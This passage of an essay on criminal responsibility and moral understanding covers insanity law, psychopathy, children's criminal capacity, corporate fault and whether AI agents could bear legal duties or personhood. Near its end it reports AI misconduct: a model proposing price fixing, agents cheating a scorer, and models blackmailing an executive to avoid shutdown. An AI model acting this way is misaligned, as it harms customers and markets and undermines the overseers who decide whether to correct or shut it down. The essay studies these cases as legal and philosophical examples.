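Insanity is the main exception that refers to whether the defendant knew the act was wrong. In 1843, Daniel M'Naghten shot dead Edward Drummond, the British prime minister's private secretary, probably mistaking him for the prime minister. M'Naghten had delusions that the governing party was persecuting him, and the jury acquitted him on the ground of insanity. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that, for the defence to succeed, a disease of the mind must have caused a defect of reason such that the defendant did not know the nature and quality of his act or did not know that it was wrong. The defendant has to prove this on the balance of probabilities.

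The judges did not settle whether "wrong" meant illegal or immoral. The English Court of Criminal Appeal held that it meant illegal in *Regina v Windle* (1952). Windle had killed his wife, who often talked of suicide, with an overdose of aspirin, and he told the police he supposed they would hang him for it. Lord Goddard ruled that a man who knows his act is contrary to law is responsible for it, even if he has a defect of reason.

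The High Court of Australia refused to follow Windle later that year, in *Stapleton v The Queen*. It confirmed in *RP v The Queen* (2016) that the question in Australia is whether the accused knew that the act was wrong by the moral principles of reasonable people.

Windle and Stapleton can lead to different results for deluded killers. The American judge Benjamin Cardozo described a mother who knows that the law forbids her to kill her child but believes that God has ordered the sacrifice. She has no defence under Windle, because she knows that the killing is illegal, but she may have one under Stapleton. Another killer might know that his neighbours would be horrified but believe that the king has secretly licensed him to kill. He has a defence under Windle, because he does not know that the act is illegal.

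English law now probably denies the defence to both. The Court of Appeal reconsidered the question in *R v Keal* (2022), where a psychotic man had attacked members of his family. He knew this was illegal but felt that his delusions compelled him. According to Mental Health Law Online (2022), the court held that a defendant must show both that he did not know his act was unlawful and that he did not know it was morally wrong by the standards of ordinary people. The ICLR's law report (2022) adds that believing one has no choice is different from not knowing that the act is wrong, and that any reform is a matter for Parliament.

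Even the Australian reading is little help to a person with psychopathy, because it concerns what he knows, not what he cares about, and he usually knows that other people think killing is wrong. In *Willgoss v The Queen* (1960), the High Court of Australia rejected the argument that a killer whom psychiatrists described as a gross psychopath could not know his act was wrong without some moral feeling about it. In the terms used earlier, M'Naghten requires something close to prediction or application, but not acceptance.

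### Breyer's two killers

Some American states don't ask whether a mentally ill defendant knew right from wrong. Under a rule Kansas adopted in 1995, mental illness leads to an acquittal only if it prevented the defendant from having the mental state the crime requires (mens rea). James Kahler, who shot dead four members of his family in 2009, argued that this rule was unconstitutional. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his argument by six votes to three in *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020).

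Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, imagined two killers with severe mental illness. One shoots a man he thinks is a dog, and the other shoots a man because he thinks a dog has ordered him to. Under the traditional defence, a court could convict neither. In Kansas it must acquit the first, who did not intend to kill a human being, but can convict the second, who did. Breyer thought this difference had nothing to do with blame, because neither man could see that he was doing wrong. According to the summary in the UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*, he also argued that mental illness more often affects why people form intentions than whether they can form them, so a rule limited to intention misses most of the people the defence was for.

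Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a state violates due process only if it departs from a principle so deeply rooted that it counts as fundamental. She found too little agreement about insanity to meet that test. Four other states had rules like Kansas's, and another 16 asked whether the defendant knew the act was illegal, not whether he knew it was immoral. Kansas also lets a defendant offer evidence of any mental illness at sentencing, when a judge may send him to a hospital instead of a prison. On Kagan's account, Kansas had made its own moral judgement that someone who intentionally kills a person is not entirely blameless even if he thinks God commanded it.

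Kagan and Breyer also disagreed about what Henry de Bracton, a 13th-century judge, meant when he compared madmen to brute animals that lack reason. Kagan took him to mean that a madman, like an animal, could not form an intention to injure. Breyer replied that a lion stalking its prey acts intentionally but commits no crime, because it cannot judge the moral nature of what it does. He argued that older writers used mens rea to mean general moral blameworthiness, and that the narrower sense of a particular state of mind, such as intention, came later.

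Breyer seems right about lions, whatever Bracton meant. A lion can have a goal and choose a way to achieve it, so an inability to form intentions cannot explain why lions are not prosecuted. But the legal question was only whether states may choose a rule like Kansas's, and Kagan answered it without endorsing the rule. By Breyer's count, 45 states still had an insanity defence that took some account of blameworthiness beyond mens rea.

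### The Model Penal Code and psychopathy

In 1962, the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Model Penal Code as a pattern for state legislatures. Section 4.01 excuses a person who, because of mental disease or defect, lacks substantial capacity either to appreciate the criminality of his conduct or to conform to the law. Legislatures can replace "criminality" with "wrongfulness". Thirteen states and the District of Columbia had versions of this test when the US Supreme Court decided Kahler v. Kansas in 2020.

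The Model Penal Code's insanity test is more generous than M'Naghten. The defendant needs to lack only substantial capacity, so he can use the defence even if he had some understanding. He can also use it if he knew what he ought to do but could not make himself do it. Brink supports this addition because a person who cannot control his conduct has no more opportunity to obey than one who cannot recognise the rule. The Code also uses "appreciate" where M'Naghten uses "know", which suggests a deeper grasp. A man who can recite the rule against robbery, but to whom a cashier's terror means nothing, might know that robbery is wrong without appreciating it.

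The second part of section 4.01 seems designed to stop him using this argument. Under it, an abnormality shown only by repeated criminal or antisocial conduct is not a mental disease or defect. Without such a limit, a long criminal record could become evidence for an acquittal. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, many states have followed the Code in barring psychopaths from the defence. However, the word "only" leaves a gap. Clinicians also diagnose psychopathy from shallow emotions and a lack of remorse, so a defendant could argue that his crimes are not the only sign of his condition. Oregon's statute avoids the problem by excluding personality disorders by name.

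Stephen Morse calls psychopaths morally colour blind and thinks the law should excuse those with severe psychopathy. In the passage that Godman and Jefferson quote, he argues that psychopaths know the facts and the rules but do not understand the point of morality, so only the fear of punishment gives them a reason to respect other people's rights. He concludes that they do not deserve blame or punishment, though the state might still detain them for being dangerous, rather than for committing a crime, through civil commitment.

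One reply is that the criminal law needs to give people only one reason to obey it, the fear of punishment. Holmes's bad man can obey the law without caring about his neighbours, and so can a psychopath who behaves when a police officer is watching. Brink's account is compatible with this reply. He suggests that moral responsibility requires the capacity to recognise and follow moral norms, whereas criminal responsibility requires the same capacity for the norms of the criminal law. A person could have the second capacity without the first.

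The strength of this reply depends on what a conviction means. If it is only a penalty for breaking a rule, the bad man has had fair notice of it. But Breyer quotes the legal scholar Henry Hart, who defined a crime as conduct that deserves the community's formal moral condemnation. A murder conviction certainly seems to mean more than that someone did something punishable. If it condemns him for how he regarded his victim, the exempting argument applies to the conviction as well.

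#### Public protection

People with psychopathy commit a disproportionate share of crimes compared with other psychiatric groups, and Godman and Jefferson note that courts often treat psychopathic traits as a reason for a longer sentence. Few voters would accept an excuse that let such offenders go free. Morse proposes civil commitment to avoid this outcome. Commitment might also protect the public better than prison, because it can continue for as long as a person remains dangerous, even after a fixed sentence would have ended.

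That also makes it worrying for the person detained, whom the excuse could send to a secure hospital for 20 years instead of to prison for four. American law also limits such detention. In *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state could not keep a man in a psychiatric hospital after an insanity acquittal just because he had an antisocial personality and might be dangerous, when his doctors no longer considered him mentally ill. Five years later, in *Kansas v. Hendricks*, the Court allowed the indefinite commitment of sexual offenders with a "mental abnormality" that made them likely to reoffend. Morse's proposal would therefore probably need a new statute, and legislators would have to decide whether psychopathy is an illness for the purpose of detaining people.

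#### Punishment as a public statement

Godman and Jefferson think that punishment, like blame, reaffirms norms, and that punishing someone to reaffirm them may require a weaker kind of desert. When a court sentences a robber, it tells the victim and everyone else that the robber had no right to do what he did.

This is a good reason to hold a trial and announce publicly what the offender did. It is a weaker reason to imprison him, since a court could declare that the victim was wronged and then order treatment or detention instead. The idea can also support Morse, because if punishment is a statement of condemnation, the statement should be true of the person condemned. This is roughly why Breyer would not convict the man who obeyed the dog.

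The limited evidence is a better reason for leaving the law as it is. Brink doubts that courts should recognise an excuse for psychopathy at present, given what we know about the condition, and Godman and Jefferson think that only some extreme cases might lack desert altogether. A court would have to decide whether a particular man could not care about his victims or merely didn't. No experiment can yet distinguish the two reliably, and every callous defendant would have a motive to claim that he couldn't care. If a reliable test existed, there would be a strong case for excusing those it showed to be incapable of caring.

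### Children and serious wrong

The common law has required children to understand much more. It presumed that no child under 14 was capable of crime. The prosecution could not rebut this presumption for a child under seven. To rebut it for an older child, the prosecution had to prove that he knew his act was seriously wrong, not merely naughty.

The Australian case of *RP* shows how demanding the requirement can be. RP was about eleven and a half when he twice sexually assaulted his six-year-old brother. On the first occasion he used force, put his hand over the crying boy's mouth, stopped when he heard an adult come home, and told his brother to say nothing. The trial judge inferred that RP knew this was seriously wrong. The High Court disagreed and acquitted him, because children also hide things that are only naughty, and the court would not assume that a child of that age understands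 that hurting a younger brother is seriously wrong. Tests from RP's late teens suggested very low intelligence, there were signs that someone might have abused him, and the prosecution had offered no evidence about his school or home life at the time.

Justice Gageler, who agreed with the result, accepted that RP had expected some form of punishment if anyone found out, but even this clear expectation left open whether RP understood what was wrong. In England, by contrast, an adult's plea of insanity fails if the adult knew that the act was illegal.

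The court also observed that children understand some wrongs earlier than others. A child with possessions of his own will probably understand why theft is wrong before he understands why fraud or forgery is. The five-year-old who keeps the coin, though too young for any of these courts to try, might understand that she mustn't take money from a purse but not that a false promise can be another way of taking it.

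England abolished the presumption in 1998. Some lawyers argued that a child could still raise a lack of understanding as a defence, but in 2009 the House of Lords held that Parliament had abolished that defence too. A child of ten in England can therefore be convicted on much the same terms as an adult. In 1954 the legal scholar Glanville Williams complained that under the old rule, the more warped a child's moral standards were, the safer he was from the criminal law. The Supreme Court later made a similar complaint about dishonesty. Williams's complaint has some force if a conviction leads to help, as he assumed it would, but less if it leads to 25 years in prison, the maximum for RP's offence, or a place on a register of sex offenders.

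Australia has kept the requirement in various forms. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Proving the criminal responsibility of children* lists New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia as applying the common law presumption, and the other jurisdictions as using statutes instead. Under the federal criminal code, as quoted in Mondaq's *Doli Incapax and the Age of Criminal Responsibility in Australia*, a child aged 10 to 13 is responsible only if the prosecution proves that the child knew the conduct was wrong. Bar News' *Capacity to know that the act was morally wrong* (2023) reported a plan to raise the minimum age of criminal responsibility in Victoria from 10 to 12, and the state's parliament passed the change in 2024.

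### An agent that knows the penalty and sees no wrong

Suppose a human defendant knows what he is doing, knows that it is illegal and can estimate the penalty, but sees nothing wrong with it. These rules would treat him as follows.

| Rule | Would his lack of moral understanding be a defence? |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mens rea, and the Kansas rule | No, because he intends the act and knows the facts |
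| M'Naghten in England | No, because he knows that the act is illegal |
| M'Naghten in Australia | Only if a disease of the mind also stops him knowing that ordinary people would think it wrong |
| Model Penal Code | Possibly, if the state's version says "wrongfulness", he does not "appreciate" the wrong, and he has a disorder that the exclusion does not cover |
| The Australian rule for children | Yes, if he is aged 10 to 13, unless the prosecution proves that he knew the act was seriously wrong |

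A machine with the same outlook may not be as guilty as an adult would be, even if it knows something about the law. Claude Opus 5, for example, identified the law against price fixing in a simulation and later proposed similar arrangements. A human manager who did that in a real market could hardly plead ignorance. A version of the refund program that subtracted likely fines from its expected balance would also know something about penalties, at least in the sense that it could predict them.

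But the law can require so little proof of moral understanding in adults because it assumes they have it. Every defendant is presumed sane, and nearly every adult has spent years learning what other people may demand of him. If such a person intended to cheat a customer, we can therefore infer a good deal about his attitude to her. We can infer much less from the same intention in an agent that never had moral understanding. Breyer's lion, for example, intends to kill, but nobody infers that it holds its prey in contempt.

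The insanity defence is a poor model for such an agent because it requires a disease or defect, and the refund program works exactly as its designer intended. The rule for children is a closer fit because it concerns a capacity that has not developed, rather than one damaged by illness. Courts already treat an adult who sends a small child to steal as the thief. Yet children are also treated leniently because they are expected to mature, whereas the refund program will not come to understand its obligations to customers as it ages.

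If the analogy with people holds at all, it supports treating the program as outside the criminal law more than convicting it. Morse's proposal for psychopaths suggests that, instead of convicting the program, someone could restrict it or switch it off because it is dangerous, without claiming that it deserves this. Civil commitment is troubling because it takes away a person's liberty for what he might do, but that objection does not apply to the program unless it has interests of its own.

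## Holding companies and machines to account

Switching off the refund program would protect future customers, but it would not repay the ones it has already cheated or let them know they were wronged. Holding an agent to account serves several purposes, and a target that suits one may be useless for another. Courts faced this problem long before computers, when they penalised carts, pigs and ships.

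### Carts, pigs and a pirate ship

For centuries, English law confiscated objects and animals that caused a person's death. Lawyers called such a thing a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God", although the Crown or a local lord usually received it. In practice, a coroner's jury valued the cart or horse and the owner paid that sum. The rule became more important with the railways. After a fatal accident at Sonning in 1841, a jury set a deodand of 1,000 pounds on the Great Western Railway's engine and trucks. Parliament abolished deodands in 1846 and, in the same year, first allowed families to claim compensation from whoever was at fault for a relative's death.

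Some European courts went further and put animals on trial. The historian E. P. Evans collected many of these cases in a 1906 book. In 1457, a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. Her six piglets had blood on them, but the court spared them because nobody could prove they had helped. It is hard to know whether the judges thought the sow had understood her crime. They may mainly have wanted to show the village that the law had dealt with the boy's death.

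The US Supreme Court gave clearer reasons in the *Malek Adhel* case (1844). The ship's captain had attacked several other vessels on a voyage from New York without the owners' knowledge. The court let the government confiscate the ship, though not the cargo. Justice Joseph Story wrote that the law treats the ship itself as the offender, whatever its owner has done. His justification was that confiscation might be the only adequate way to stop such attacks or compensate the victims, not that the ship was wicked.

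Similar reasoning applies when someone sues a ship for damage it caused. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, explain that a ship's owner may live abroad or hide behind several companies, while the ship is in the harbour. A court can therefore arrest the ship and sell it if nobody pays. The rule about innocent owners also survives. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the US Supreme Court let a state confiscate a car in which a man had met a prostitute, although his wife owned half of it and knew nothing about the meeting.

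### What each purpose requires

The table lists five purposes of holding an agent to account and what each requires of the agent. A ship, for example, can serve as security for a debt without understanding debts, but it cannot accept that it did wrong.

| Purpose | What the target must have | Does this need normative understanding? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating victims | Assets that a court can reach, or somebody else who must pay | No |
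| Disabling the offender | A body, account or computer that others can restrain, seize or switch off | No |
| Deterring | The ability to predict a penalty and change its choices, and something to lose | No |
| Condemning | An attitude to the victim that deserves condemnation | Yes, on the exempting argument |
| Inviting an answer or reform | The ability to grasp a complaint and to change because it is justified | Yes |

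Leibo and colleagues give a similar list of what sanctions achieve, but they count any correction as reform, including feedback that teaches an AI agent not to repeat an error. An engineer who retrained a system until it paid its refunds would, in Strawson's terms, be managing it, just as he would if he recalibrated a thermostat. But someone who asks a trader to reform hopes she will see why the customer was right.

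"Condemning" can also refer to either the act or the agent. A court can condemn the act by declaring that nobody was entitled to keep the customers' money, whatever the agent's capacities. Condemning the agent as well implies that it had some objectionable attitude. Scanlon's side would attribute such an attitude even to a psychopath who cannot grasp moral reasons. They therefore require less of an agent than the exempting argument does, but it must still make judgements about what counts as a reason.

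A penalty can deter an agent that has no moral understanding, but only if the agent has enough to lose. Suppose the refund program has 5,000 pounds and withholds 40-pound refunds from 200 customers, which raises its balance to 13,000 pounds. The fine is 50,000 pounds, and the chance of detection is 25%. If the program could pay in full, its expected fine would be 12,500 pounds, which is more than the 8,000 pounds it gains. But a court can take only the 13,000 pounds the program has, so its expected loss is 0.25 × 13,000 = 3,250 pounds, and it still withholds the refunds.

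One solution comes from Rome, where slave owners could give their slaves a separate fund to trade with and were liable only up to the value of that fund. Leibo and colleagues suggest similarly requiring AI agents to hold registered capital or insurance. If the refund program had to deposit 50,000 pounds before trading, the fine would work as intended. The program might still escape the fine by copying itself and moving its money. Leibo and colleagues compare this to directors who wind up an indebted company and start another, and point out that people can't change their bodies and relationships as easily.

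### Whether a company can be at fault

Lord Thurlow, an 18th-century Lord Chancellor, is supposed to have complained that a company has no soul to damn and no body to kick. American courts have nevertheless convicted companies of crimes for more than a century. Gless, Silverman and Weigend explain in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016) that under federal law a company is liable for a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and for the company's benefit. For some crimes, the Model Penal Code also requires a senior manager to have been involved. German law allows only administrative fines against companies, because many German lawyers believe that a company cannot act or realise that its conduct is wrong.

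These rules work badly for wrongs that no single person commits. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry blamed sloppiness at every level of the company. The company's manslaughter trial still collapsed, because the prosecution had to show that at least one senior individual was guilty and could not. A 2007 Act allowed British juries to convict a company based on how its senior managers organised its work.

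In the refund company, the knowledge is similarly divided between the complaints team and the finance team. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), where a bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals, an American court allowed a jury to treat the bank as knowing everything its employees knew between them. The same reasoning would help to show that the refund company knew it was breaking its promises, but not that it meant to cheat anyone, because two innocent intentions do not add up to a guilty one.

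#### Pettit's three conditions

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit discussed the ferry disaster in *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007). He argues that an agent is fit to be held responsible for a choice if it meets three conditions:

1. It faces a choice between options that differ in value, such as paying a customer and cheating her.
2. It has the understanding and the evidence to judge which option is better.
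3. It has enough control to choose on the basis of that judgement.

Companies face such choices. The second condition is harder to establish, because a company's judgements may seem to be only those of its directors. Pettit's answer relies on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company owes a refund only if the goods were faulty, the customer complained in time and the person who promised the refund had the authority to do so. Three directors vote as follows.

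| | Were the goods faulty? | Was the complaint in time? | Was the promise authorised? | Should we pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First director | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second director | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reason for paying has majority support among the company's three directors, yet all three vote against paying. The company cannot follow both sets of votes without contradicting itself. If it follows the votes on the reasons, it will pay, on a judgement that none of its directors shares. Pettit thinks that any group which tries to be consistent over time must sometimes reach such judgements, and that its judgements are therefore its own.

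Pettit argues that a company can meet the third condition, control, even though people carry out everything it does. He compares a company with boiling water that cracks a sealed flask. A particular molecule breaks the glass, but the temperature of the water made it almost certain that one of them would. A company can similarly arrange its affairs so that somebody will send the refunds, whoever is on duty that day. This seems right for companies with working procedures. The employee is responsible too, since unlike a molecule she can refuse.

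Pettit also argues that treating a group as responsible can help make it responsible. Parents sometimes hold a teenager responsible for a choice before he is quite ready, hoping this will make him ready. Similarly, if outsiders hold a loosely organised group responsible for what it does, its members have a reason to create procedures for judging and controlling its conduct. The refund company might respond to its first prosecution by hiring somebody to check that it pays what it promises.

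This is a good reason to hold companies to account, but it concerns making them responsible in future. It does not show that the refund company deserved blame for the refunds it withheld before anyone treated it as responsible. It also assumes that the group has what it needs to become responsible. A company does, because its directors already know what a promise is and can write this knowledge into its rules, but nobody could make the refund program responsible by resenting it.

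#### Guilt without feeling

Pettit's conditions do not mention emotion, but many philosophers think that blame calls on a wrongdoer to feel guilty, and hardly anyone thinks that a company literally feels anything. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess reply that although companies are not conscious, a company can be in a state that functions like guilt. A guilty person recognises that she failed to take a demand seriously, keeps returning to the failure, and wants to apologise, make amends and do better. A company can accept a fault, keep it on the board's agenda, repay its victims and change its procedures, all because of values it is committed to.

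When a company apologises or makes amends, it is often just public relations, but we can test its sincerity much as we test a person's. If an audit shows that a shop underpaid some refunds six years ago, and the shop repays customers who never noticed, fear of bad publicity is a poor explanation. If the shop apologises only after a newspaper has the story, the apology is more likely to be insincere.

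Amy Sepinwall argues in *Blame, Emotion, and the Corporation* (2017) that an agent is a fit target of blame only if it can feel the blame, and that a company has no feelings. Its directors may feel terrible, but that distress is theirs and not the company's. On this view, a company's apology could be useful as a public statement but could not express remorse felt by the company.

Each side seems right about a different purpose of holding companies to account. If we want a company to answer for a wrong and reform, an internal state that makes it recognise the wrong and put it right gives the victims almost everything they could ask for. Like the woman numb with depression, a company might accept that it owes a refund without feeling anything. Some people also want wrongdoers to suffer for what they did, and Sepinwall's argument shows why a company cannot satisfy them.

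When a court fines a company, other people bear the cost. Gless and colleagues say that such fines are meant to affect the shareholders, members or managers rather than the company itself. This may be acceptable for deterrence, since shareholders can replace a board that keeps incurring fines. But it is hard to say that such a fine gives the guilty what they deserve, particularly if most shareholders bought their shares after the offence.

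### Extending the argument to AI

Christian List, who developed much of the theory of group agents with Pettit, extended it to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He points out that companies and AI systems are both non-human, goal-directed agents and can cause harm for which no individual seems fully responsible. He tentatively concludes that an AI system could in principle be a responsible agent if it could judge what it ought to do and act on that judgement, as some companies can. He does not claim that existing systems can do this. He recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to work as moral agents or somebody else has accepted liability.

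The comparison rebuts the argument that only a human being could be responsible. It does less to show that an AI system is responsible, because companies get most of their normative understanding from their staff, an advantage that List's parallel can hide. A clerk who feels uneasy about the unpaid refunds can mention them at a meeting, even if the company's procedures don't require it. A company controlled only by software would have no such clerk, so any normative understanding would have to come from its designers.

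### Why punishing a machine seems pointless

Gless and colleagues were much less hopeful about the robots of 2016. They pointed out that German law treats blameworthiness as a constitutional requirement for punishment. In 1952, the Federal Court of Justice explained this by saying that adults can choose right over wrong. Gless and colleagues thought that robots could not do this, because they had no conscience and did not reflect on whether their actions were good or bad.

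Some German theorists explain guilt differently, holding that a crime challenges a norm and that punishment restores the public's trust that the norm still holds. According to Gless and colleagues, robots can't challenge a norm in this sense. A toddler who takes a toy doesn't question the law of property, because she isn't taking part in an argument about it, and the same is true of a robot. So this theory may not make robots easier to punish, even though it places the purpose of punishment in other people's confidence.

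They also doubt that any available sanction would punish a robot. Its owner would have to pay any fine. Destroying it might look like an execution, but would mean nothing to a machine with no will to live. Above all, a robot could not connect the sanction with its earlier fault.

Parts of this description don't fit recent AI agents well. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected to fail if the scorer caught them cheating, so they could connect a penalty with their conduct. Models have also threatened to expose an executive who planned to shut them down. Destroying such a system might at least conflict with its aims, though the threats don't show that it wanted to live. This evidence doesn't settle whether any of these systems could see a penalty as deserved. It is also hard to decide what to punish when nearly all of the agents are copies of one model, as in the Hugging Face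 case.

Gless and colleagues expect that some of this might change. They suggest that engineers could give robots a system of merits and demerits, and that a robot might then be "blamed" if it recognised its actions as undesirable and evaluated them as negative. This standard is too low, because Holmes's bad man would meet it whenever he considered the cost of a fine.

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that punishing AI would at least be coherent. They focus on harms that would be crimes if a person had caused them, but for which no human is sufficiently to blame. Criminal law already convicts companies by attributing employees' states of mind to them, and convicts people of strict liability offences without proof of fault. A court could also say that a system intended a result if it gathered information and adjusted its actions to bring that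 result about. Punishing the system might give its developers and owners a reason to take more care, and might assure victims that society takes the wrong seriously.

Abbott and Sarch still advise against convicting programs. The benefits would be small, and lawmakers would have to rework much of criminal law to get them. Modest extensions of people's criminal and civil liability could achieve most of the same things. Their conclusion seems right for the refund program. Its customers want their money and perhaps a public finding that somebody treated them badly, and convicting the program would take a lot of legal change to provide either.

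### Duties for AI agents without rights

The law could impose duties on AI agents without punishing them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe (2025) imagines two kinds of agent that loyally serve the person who instructs them. A law-following AI refuses to break the law for that person, while an "AI henchman" breaks it whenever doing so is, on balance, in the person's interests.

A competent AI henchman would obey most laws most of the time, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid a police search. Like Holmes's bad man, it would care about the law only because of the penalties, though it would be avoiding them on its employer's behalf. It might also be a better criminal than a human employee, since it would have no selfish reason to betray its employer and its memory could be erased. O'Keefe thinks many people would buy one, because every legal limit on an agent gets in the way of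 something its user wants.

O'Keefe's proposal depends on a new legal category, the legal actor, which can act in its own right and has legal duties but, unlike a full legal person, need not have any rights. The law already separates rights from duties in the case of small children, who have rights but few duties because they can hardly reason about what they owe to other people. O'Keefe argues that an entity which can reason about the law, and change its behaviour accordingly, can have duties even if the law protects none of its interests. We blame the stabber rather than the knife, but if a knife could tell that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

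O'Keefe admits that the main precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which he mentions for completeness and not as a model. The objection to slavery was that enslaved people had interests of their own. He leaves open whether AI agents have interests too, but if they do, the proposal would look much worse.

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, argues for giving AI agents legal duties of their own. Courts could instead ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law, but O'Keefe expects this comparison to become strained. Nobody can say what the law requires of a person who deals with hundreds of people at once, copies himself and then wipes his memory. The comparison also cannot work for rules that apply only to AI. And an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one, so that rule can extend to AI agents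 only if they can have duties to breach.

Another objection is that many legal duties depend on mental states, which AI agents lack. O'Keefe answers that courts infer even a human defendant's intentions from outward evidence. Courts could treat an agent as knowing whatever its user told it, and look at its instructions, its written reasoning and, one day, its internal workings. He accepts that written reasoning can mislead.

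*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) makes a similar point without proposing a new category. AI agents are already subject to the law in a practical sense, because an agent that collects data for a start-up will either follow websites' terms of use or not, whatever its legal status.

A legal duty of this kind would require less than normative understanding. The agent must be able to apply the law to new cases, so the refund program would not qualify, but a language model might. The agent need not accept the law as a reason, as long as it reliably refuses to break the law. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the more ambitious possibility that an AI system might take Hart's internal point of view, accepting the law as a standard for its own actions, which would matter most where enforcement is weak.

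### Doubts about law-following AI

More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, and O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report their doubts in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Some of these doubts are about agents obeying the law too strictly. People often dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and legislators may have written a rule without expecting anyone to apply it every time. A delivery agent that never let a van stop in a restricted street, even for thirty seconds, would obey the law more strictly than almost any human driver.

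Somebody also has to decide how the agent should read the law. Lawyers disagree about whether to follow a statute's wording or its purpose, and a designer's choice between them would apply in millions of cases. An agent might also learn to discriminate. If it learned that men commit more violent crimes than women, it could refuse a man's request but grant the same one from a woman.

It is also unclear how careful an AI agent must be. Much of the law requires people to act reasonably, and language models often judge reasonableness in similar ways to people. In one study that O'Keefe and colleagues report, human jurors and language models both gave more weight to whether a precaution was common than to whether it was worth its cost. But a human standard may be too low for a system that can do some tasks far better than people can.

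The workshop's most basic question was whether law-following AI is necessary. If the people behind an AI agent have to pay for the harm it does, they already have a reason to prevent that harm. Some participants thought this would be enough for private companies. Others pointed out that insurers would often pay instead, and that insurance against cyberattacks seems not to have improved security much. Few disputed that liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human officials, because an AI agent may not fear prison or disgrace as an official may. The case for law-following design is therefore strongest for governments, though it depends on governments being willing to bind themselves.

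Technical doubts are just as serious. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) objects that a trained AI system is not code in the usual sense, so nobody can make illegal conduct impossible by writing a rule into it. O'Keefe doesn't rely on fixed rules, since he expects systems to reason about the law as they go. But a written rule can't guarantee that they will act on that reasoning either, and the models that sent the blackmail message did so after calling blackmail unethical.

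Obeying existing law may not be enough. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* warns that some acts are harmless when a person does them but harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale. For example, a customer who complains to a shop every day is a nuisance, but a million agents doing the same could force it to close, possibly without any of them breaking a law.

### The case for making AI a legal person

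A legal person can hold rights and duties, so it can own money, make contracts and go to court. Leibo and colleagues argue that we should ask which rights and duties it would be useful to give an AI system, rather than whether it really is a person. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. On this approach, an AI agent might be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote.

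In the main example from Leibo and colleagues, someone builds an agent that, like the refund program, pays its own running costs. The builder dies, and years later the agent harms somebody, leaving no owner to sue. A rule that every agent must have a responsible owner or guardian would fail here, because owners can die or hide. Leibo and colleagues would let courts treat such an agent like a ship, by seizing its money or "arresting" its software. They would also let courts cancel its registration, after which other businesses would refuse to deal with it.

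This is a strong argument for making sure that courts can find AI agents and reach their assets, but a weaker one for personhood, since the court confiscated the *Malek Adhel* even though the ship could not own property or sign a contract. Leibo and colleagues also cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that an AI agent with no property has nothing to lose, so giving it property rights would make it possible to deter it. But this helps only if the agent responds to losses, and it would also give a badly designed agent more resources.

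### Hiding behind the machine

In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and the Commission did not adopt it. Also in 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned that people could use artificial persons to escape their own liability. The owner of the refund program, for example, could regularly withdraw its profits. Customers who won a case against the program would then find its account empty, and the owner would say that the program was the one liable.

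Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, answers that lawmakers construct legal responsibility and can make both the machine and the people behind it responsible. O'Keefe likewise insists that duties for AI agents would not relieve their developers or users of responsibility. Both seem right in principle. The danger is in letting a machine's liability replace its owner's, and a legislature can impose duties on the machine without allowing this. It is less clear whether legislators would refuse companies that asked to be shielded from liability in this way.

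Courts can also avoid the question of personhood. Gervais and Nay, whose paper the law firm Jones Walker summarises, distinguish an AI system's legal status from the attribution of its conduct. A court could treat a program's false promise as legally significant and attribute it to the business that used the program, without deciding the program's legal status. This would be enough for most disputes about refunds.

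Several American states have ruled out personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a statute that also covers animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, the weather and astronomical objects, among other things. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems incapable of consciousness and stop them from marrying or owning property.

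Critics of AI personhood disagree about what the law should adopt instead. The Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* recommends treating AI as a tool, so that ordinary product liability applies. If a court sees a system as more independent, the paper suggests relying on cases about animals, because these also reserve legal rights and duties for humans.

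O'Keefe's proposal might be compatible with these statutes, since a legal actor is not a full legal person. However, a court could decide that imposing duties on an AI agent comes too close to treating it as a person. Courts can still serve most of the purposes of accountability under the bans. A court in Utah could not recognise the refund program as a person, but it could presumably freeze the account that holds the customers' money and order the hosting company to switch the program off.

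## Whether designers are to blame for agents built only to survive and grow

A court could freeze the refund program's account and return the customers' money, but that would do nothing about the designer, who instructed the program only to stay solvent and grow. Under the main theories of blame, the program is not blameworthy, so if anyone is to blame for the missing refunds, the designer is the obvious candidate.

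Her defence is that she never asked for any cheating and may not have known that the program was promising refunds. The case against her runs as follows:

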